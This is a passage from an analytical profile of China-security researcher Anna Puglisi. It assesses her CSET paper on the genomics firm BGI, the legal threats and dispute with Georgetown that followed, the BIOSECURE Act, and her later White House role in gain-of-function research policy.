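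Puglisi had anticipated the charge of prejudice. She opened her 2021 statement by recalling her immigrant grandparents and saying there was "no room for xenophobia or ethnic profiling". Most people of Chinese ethnicity take no part in technology transfer, she wrote, and China's conduct exposes them to unjustified criticism. She called for a "two-handed" response that protects people whom the Communist Party targets while dealing with those who break the rules. She added that the party increasingly recruits people who are not ethnically Chinese. She argued that abandoning openness would only help China, because it would discredit every reasonable safeguard and deprive the United States of foreign-born scientists. But she thought the present arrangement was not truly open, since Chinese partners often withheld data and access that Americans gave freely.

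These replies appear sincere and rule out the crudest policies, but they do not remove the difficulty. Puglisi acknowledged in a footnote to her September 2023 testimony that most Chinese talent programmes still focus on ethnic Chinese, whatever their citizenship. Rules on those programmes will therefore mainly affect scientists of Chinese descent, even if officials apply them fairly. She also accused Beijing of presenting any change in American policy as ethnic profiling to divert attention from its own behaviour. Beijing may well do so, but an American scientist can have good reason to make the same complaint, and Beijing's motives do not affect whether it is true.

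Her most troubling claim is that Chinese visitors, "however well-meaning they are personally", are to some degree beholden to their country's system. She makes it in her 2021 and September 2023 testimony, but not in the AI statement. If a visa decision rests on what Beijing might one day force an applicant to do, nothing in the applicant's own record can answer that concern. A rule that every researcher must disclose foreign funding avoids this problem because it applies to what people themselves do.

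## The BGI dispute and later posts, 2024 to 2026

On 9 May 2024 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a paper about the Chinese genomics company BGI. Puglisi wrote it with Chryssa Rask, a private equity investor, and had left the centre before it was published. Within three months lawyers for two Chinese companies had threatened her, and by September she was accusing Georgetown of failing to protect her.

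BGI, formerly the Beijing Genomics Institute, grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and worked on the Human Genome Project. In 2010, money from the state-owned China Development Bank allowed it to buy 128 sequencing machines from the American company Illumina, which made it one of the largest sequencing centres in the world. The group now has two listed companies. BGI Genomics sells sequencing and genetic tests, and MGI Tech makes sequencing machines that compete with Illumina's. MGI also owns Complete Genomics, a Californian firm that BGI bought in 2013 with US government clearance.

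In *China, Biotechnology, and BGI*, which CSET published, Puglisi and Rask call the group China's national champion in biotechnology, meaning a company that a state supports to lead its industry at home and abroad. Using annual reports, MGI's 2022 prospectus and commercial databases, they found 445 companies, institutes, branches and banks connected with BGI. Their main claims are that most shareholders of both listed companies have ties to the Chinese Communist Party, that state "guidance funds" have invested directly in both, and that the same people hold senior posts across the two companies and the state.

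### Testing the three claims

Readers can check the first claim against the ownership tables at the back of the paper. Puglisi and Rask looked at every holder of publicly traded shares with a stake of about 0.05 per cent or more. They looked separately at the private shareholders, whose individual stakes they could not find.

| | BGI Genomics | MGI Tech |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked holders of public shares | 12 of 24 | 22 of 29 |
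| Stake of those state-linked holders | 9.9% | 21.9% |
| Stake of company insiders and affiliates | 47.5% | 53.3% |
| State-linked private shareholders | 22 of 41 | 12 of 16 |

So the claim holds if one counts shareholders, though only just for BGI Genomics. It does not hold for the shares that they are known to own. The state's full stake could be larger, because the private holdings are a blank, but the paper cannot show that it is a majority. The summary reaches 57 per cent of BGI Genomics and 69 per cent of MGI by adding the state-linked holders to the insiders. Most of the insiders' portion belongs to the founder, Wang Jian, and to BGI's own holding companies, and the tables mark these as having no party affiliation. (BGI Group itself has a party affiliation in one table and none in another, an awkward slip given what the argument is about.)

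The label "state-linked" also covers very different investors. Hubei Science and Technology Investment Group, which holds 2.4 per cent of MGI, exists to develop a province's economy, and its purchase looks like industrial policy. But the label also covers Macau's monetary authority, the national social security fund and a fund manager that the Bank of China owns jointly with BlackRock. Puglisi and Rask concede that owning shares does not necessarily bring control, but they reasonably argue that a shareholder list still shows where a company gets its capital and who might influence it.

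The second claim concerns guidance funds, which mix public and private money and are supposed to serve industrial policy as well as earn a return. A government sponsor typically puts up 20 to 30 per cent, and state companies, banks and other investors supply the rest. China had set up 2,107 of these funds by the end of 2022 and raised about $920 billion. Puglisi and Rask name several investors in BGI and MGI that are guidance funds or that manage them. A firm that manages a guidance fund may also manage other people's money, so its investment may not have come from the guidance fund. Puglisi and Rask admit that they could not tell which pool of capital Shenzhen Capital Group, a state-owned investor in BGI, had used.

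Their evidence is stronger on BGI's 2020 share sale, which raised about $310 million from five investors. They call all five state-owned, but their own appendix describes one, Tianjin Liren, as a private fund business set up by the investment firm Hillhouse. Most of the named buyers were still state-linked.

Some of the financial evidence, such as that on share pledging (borrowing money against shares), is weaker than it looks. Puglisi and Rask cite research in which controlling shareholders pledged an average of 38 per cent of shares at private listed companies in China and 8 per cent at state-owned ones. They place BGI between the two because 19 per cent of its total shares were pledged. But the averages appear to refer to the controlling shareholder's own holding, and BGI's controlling shareholder had pledged 51 per cent of its holding. By that measure, BGI looks less like a state-owned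 company than the average private one does.

The third claim combines one about ties between BGI and MGI with another about ties to the state. The ties between the companies are clear. Wang chaired both, and MGI's chief executive had earlier run BGI Group. The ties to the state are looser. Xu Xun, BGI Group's executive director, also headed a provincial state laboratory and the national gene bank, which BGI runs for the government. Two other executives had been officials before they joined, one as mayor of the city of Jining and one as a party secretary in Suzhou. Running the national gene bank is much better evidence of a close relationship than hiring former officials, who work for large companies in many countries.

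The evidence that BGI received state support is stronger than the evidence about its ownership. BGI received money from the development bank and, when it listed on the stock exchange, had more than $30 million in subsidies. In 2021 two ministries issued procurement rules covering 315 local products, including MGI's sequencers, and MGI told investors that the trend towards domestic suppliers was an opportunity. MGI's share of the Chinese market rose from 13 per cent in 2020 to 39 per cent in 2022. Puglisi and Rask attribute that rise at least partly to government support, and elsewhere they say industrial policy and state purchasing were largely responsible for BGI's accelerated growth. They also write that BGI collected genetic data from more than 18 million people in Xinjiang for the state, and that journals retracted several BGI studies of facial features and ancestry over doubts about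 consent.

They recommended protecting Americans' genetic data, helping American and allied companies compete, and treating the research base as critical infrastructure, much as Puglisi had in her earlier testimony. As in the Huawei study that Puglisi co-wrote, they expected tariffs and export controls to achieve little.

### The BIOSECURE Act

The paper appeared while Congress was considering the BIOSECURE Act, a bill to stop federal agencies from buying from BGI, MGI and a few other Chinese biotechnology firms, or from contractors that use their equipment. Members had introduced the first versions some months earlier, so the bill did not originate with the paper. Puglisi took part in the public debate, telling the Associated Press, "Competition is one thing. Unfair competition is another thing." CSET's *US rivalry with China expands to biotech* reproduced the comment.

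The House passed the bill in September 2024, but it did not become law in that Congress. A revised version went into the defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. The revised version requires the White House budget office to draw up a list of companies, rather than naming any itself. It also covers biotechnology firms on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which already included BGI in 2024. A list that officials can extend partly meets Puglisi's objection that there will always be another company at the centre of the debate and that policy should address China's whole system.

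### The letters and the hearing

Puglisi gave her account of the dispute on 19 September 2024, in testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. She told the committee that in September 2023, when the paper was nearly finished, CSET's executive director gave a Chinese official her direct email address. The first secretary of the Chinese embassy then emailed her to criticise her testimony to a Senate committee and to the Canadian House of Commons, and her remarks to the press about the science agreement between the United States and China. He objected especially to her complaint that China did not reciprocate in joint research. By her description, the email did not concern BGI, so only its timing connects it with the paper.

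On 17 June 2024, lawyers for BGI sent the first legal letter, which accused Puglisi of defamation and asked her and CSET to retract the paper, say that she had been wrong and stop discussing the analysis. In July, MGI's lawyers wrote to ask for changes. Both companies used established American law firms in Washington. Puglisi's written and spoken accounts agree that the letters disputed the companies' ties to the state and the advantages they gained from Chinese policy, but differ on the remaining complaint. In writing, she said it was about treating biotechnology as a national security issue, while at the hearing she said it was about China's use of genetic data, including data from ethnic minorities in Xinjiang.

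In an unsigned statement to the magazine National Review for its article *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm's Threats*, BGI said that Puglisi had distorted public financial information and wrongly claimed that the government controlled the company. It argued that state investors held its shares much as American public pension funds hold shares in listed companies, and that its founders and executives owned the group. It described its work as purely civilian and scientific.

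The ownership tables partly support BGI's reply, because the largest known stakes belong to insiders and some of the state-linked holders are ordinary fund managers. But the pension comparison doesn't hold for the development bank and the provincial investment agencies, which invest to carry out policy. It also doesn't address the Reuters reports, mentioned by National Review, that BGI had worked with the Chinese military on the genetics of soldiers at high altitude. BGI also overstated Puglisi's claims, but only slightly, because she and Rask refer at one point to the party and state's "control and influence" over the group.

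BGI also urged the magazine to investigate whether Puglisi had a connection with the bill's sponsors or with "the dominant company in the genomics market". It offered no evidence of either connection.

Puglisi described the letters as lawfare, the use of legal action as a weapon. Such threats can do harm even when the claim is weak. The Wire China reported that the Chinese carmaker BYD sued the Alliance for American Manufacturing, a non-profit group, in 2020 for calling the company an arm of the Chinese state. The alliance won, and the Supreme Court declined to hear BYD's appeal in 2022. By then the alliance had spent nearly $400,000, just under a tenth of its annual budget, and its insurer had dropped part of its cover because the group criticised Chinese companies.

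Jill Goldenziel, a law professor at the National Defense University who testified beside Puglisi, warned about Chinese legal warfare but told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that it would take more research to know if the Chinese state was behind the libel suits. She added that many might be the ordinary tactics of businesses defending their interests (hearing transcript, *How the CCP Uses the Law to Silence Critics*, 2024).

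Neither BGI nor MGI had sued Puglisi when National Review reported on the hearing. It is unclear whether either sued later. BGI did not get its retraction. In July 2026, CSET's web page for the paper still carried all three claims.

### Georgetown's part

Puglisi sharply criticised her former employer, Georgetown. She said the university had promised to support her but had "to this point refused to indemnify" her, that is, to cover the cost of her defence. She called this an example of elite capture, in which a foreign state gains influence over another country's leading institutions. Members of both parties supported her. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said anyone was free to criticise an academic paper but suing over one was absurd, and he offered to contact the university himself.

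After the hearing, Dewey Murdick, then CSET's executive director, replied on LinkedIn that the centre and the university stood "fully behind the report" and would defend it and its authors if the letters led to formal legal action. He said they had told Puglisi this and that "any insinuation otherwise is false". By his account, she had chosen to hire her own lawyer and declined the university's, whose help remained available for any litigation over her work at Georgetown. National Review reported no reply from him about the embassy email. He has since moved to another post at the university, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*.

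The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Georgetown offered its own lawyers if there was a lawsuit. Puglisi wanted it to pay for hers, and she already needed a lawyer to deal with the letters. She had a sensible reason to want separate counsel, because a university's interests can differ from a former employee's, for instance over whether to settle. The dispute can be explained without Chinese influence at Georgetown, and she produced no evidence of such influence beyond the university's treatment of her. When asked at the hearing why CSET would not defend her, she told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that she did not understand it and did not want to speculate.

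She also complained about the internal review. She said colleagues told her she was "not being flexible" in her thinking, called some of her points a "dog-whistle" (a coded appeal to prejudice), and asked her to remove criticism of the Western financial databases that other CSET researchers used. She said they did this even though five peer reviewers had read the paper and a fact-checker had found no problems. The paper's acknowledgements do thank five reviewers and a fact-checker. Murdick accepted that CSET's reviews were difficult and said this kind of work needed them.

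At least some of the disputed criticism remained in the published summary, which criticizes PitchBook and two other databases for poor coverage of Chinese companies. Puglisi and Rask nevertheless relied on PitchBook for part of their own ownership analysis.

Puglisi found it curious that the internal comments were so similar to the points in the companies' letters. A simpler explanation than collusion is that the gap between counting shareholders and counting shares is easy to see, so a careful colleague and a hostile lawyer would both be likely to raise it. Neither the comments nor the letters seem to be public, so outsiders cannot compare them. BGI quickly used her testimony, telling National Review that her own institution had called the report a dog-whistle.

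### From Hoover to the White House

By the time of the hearing, Puglisi had started running a consulting firm that helps governments, companies and research bodies protect their technology and staff. She had also become a senior adviser to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to study what the field meant for defence, and a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University. She still held the Hoover post on 4 December 2024, when she described universities, research and commerce as a new "geopolitical battlespace" in *China's Biotechnology Goals* (Puglisi, 2024).

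She then returned to government, but the dates are hard to establish. Her biography at the Bush School of Government & Public Service lists a post, without dates, as director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. The biography seems to list her jobs from latest to earliest, which would place this post after the biotechnology commission and before her next White House job. Her Hoover Institution biography, revised after her fellowship there ended, mentions the commission but not the council. The committee chairman did not mention the council either when he introduced her in September 2024. She therefore probably joined the council in 2025, under President Trump, and not during her earlier years in government.

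Puglisi next joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The Bush School gives her title there as senior policy adviser for biosecurity and biotechnology. Around early November 2025, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, reported in an article about a missed deadline that a White House official had confirmed the office recruited her.

### Gain-of-function research

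In May 2025 Trump had signed an executive order on gain-of-function research, which causes most concern when it makes a pathogen more dangerous. The order paused the riskiest work and required OSTP to produce new rules, with different parts due in 90, 120 and 180 days. The main policy was due on 2 September. Gerald Parker, who had led the drafting of the order as head of the White House pandemic office, resigned that summer for personal reasons. When the news service reported Puglisi's recruitment, the policy was more than eight weeks late. A government shutdown that began about a month after the deadline had slowed the work further.

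Officials also disagreed about who should decide which experiments were too dangerous. Some scientists wanted an independent body to decide because they did not trust the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the research, to police itself. A former NIH insider told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the same argument took place in 2016, when OSTP and the National Security Council wanted a strict checklist with the final say at the White House. The insider said NIH leaders lobbied other agencies until the government adopted a weaker policy. Jay Bhattacharya, the agency's director in 2025, seemed undecided. He said in May that the new rules would make the dangerous research "go away forever", but by August he was calling for "a calculation".

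Puglisi's own position was not obvious to reporters. She had told *Nature* in 2023 that regulators must consider "the true risk for both not regulating it and over-regulating", a remark the news service repeated. In a short appendix to the BGI paper, she and Rask wrote that work making pathogens more virulent or transmissible bears directly on national security and that people had valid reasons to worry about it. They added that it could also help medicine prepare for future pandemics. She was plainly worried about what China might do with such research, but neither passage reads like a call for a complete ban.

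The rules had still not been issued in July 2026. In NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, a former official attributed the delay to constant turnover among the people handling these issues at the National Security Council and OSTP, but did not name anyone who had left OSTP.

The government issued its policy on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months after the September deadline. It bans federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Projects that might make biological agents more harmful will need an independent assessment. The policy also bars life sciences research involving certain countries or organisations, and high-risk work in places without adequate oversight.

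Puglisi had urged limits like these on foreign partners for years, but so had many others, and the May 2025 order predates the report of her recruitment. Bhattacharya's announcement does not mention her. No public source describes her work on the policy or shows whether she was still at OSTP when it came out.

She had left by the time the Bush School at Texas A&M University published her current, undated biography. It lists her as a visiting professor of the practice in international affairs, a title universities usually give to people who teach from professional experience. She is also a technology and security fellow at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and still has her consulting firm.
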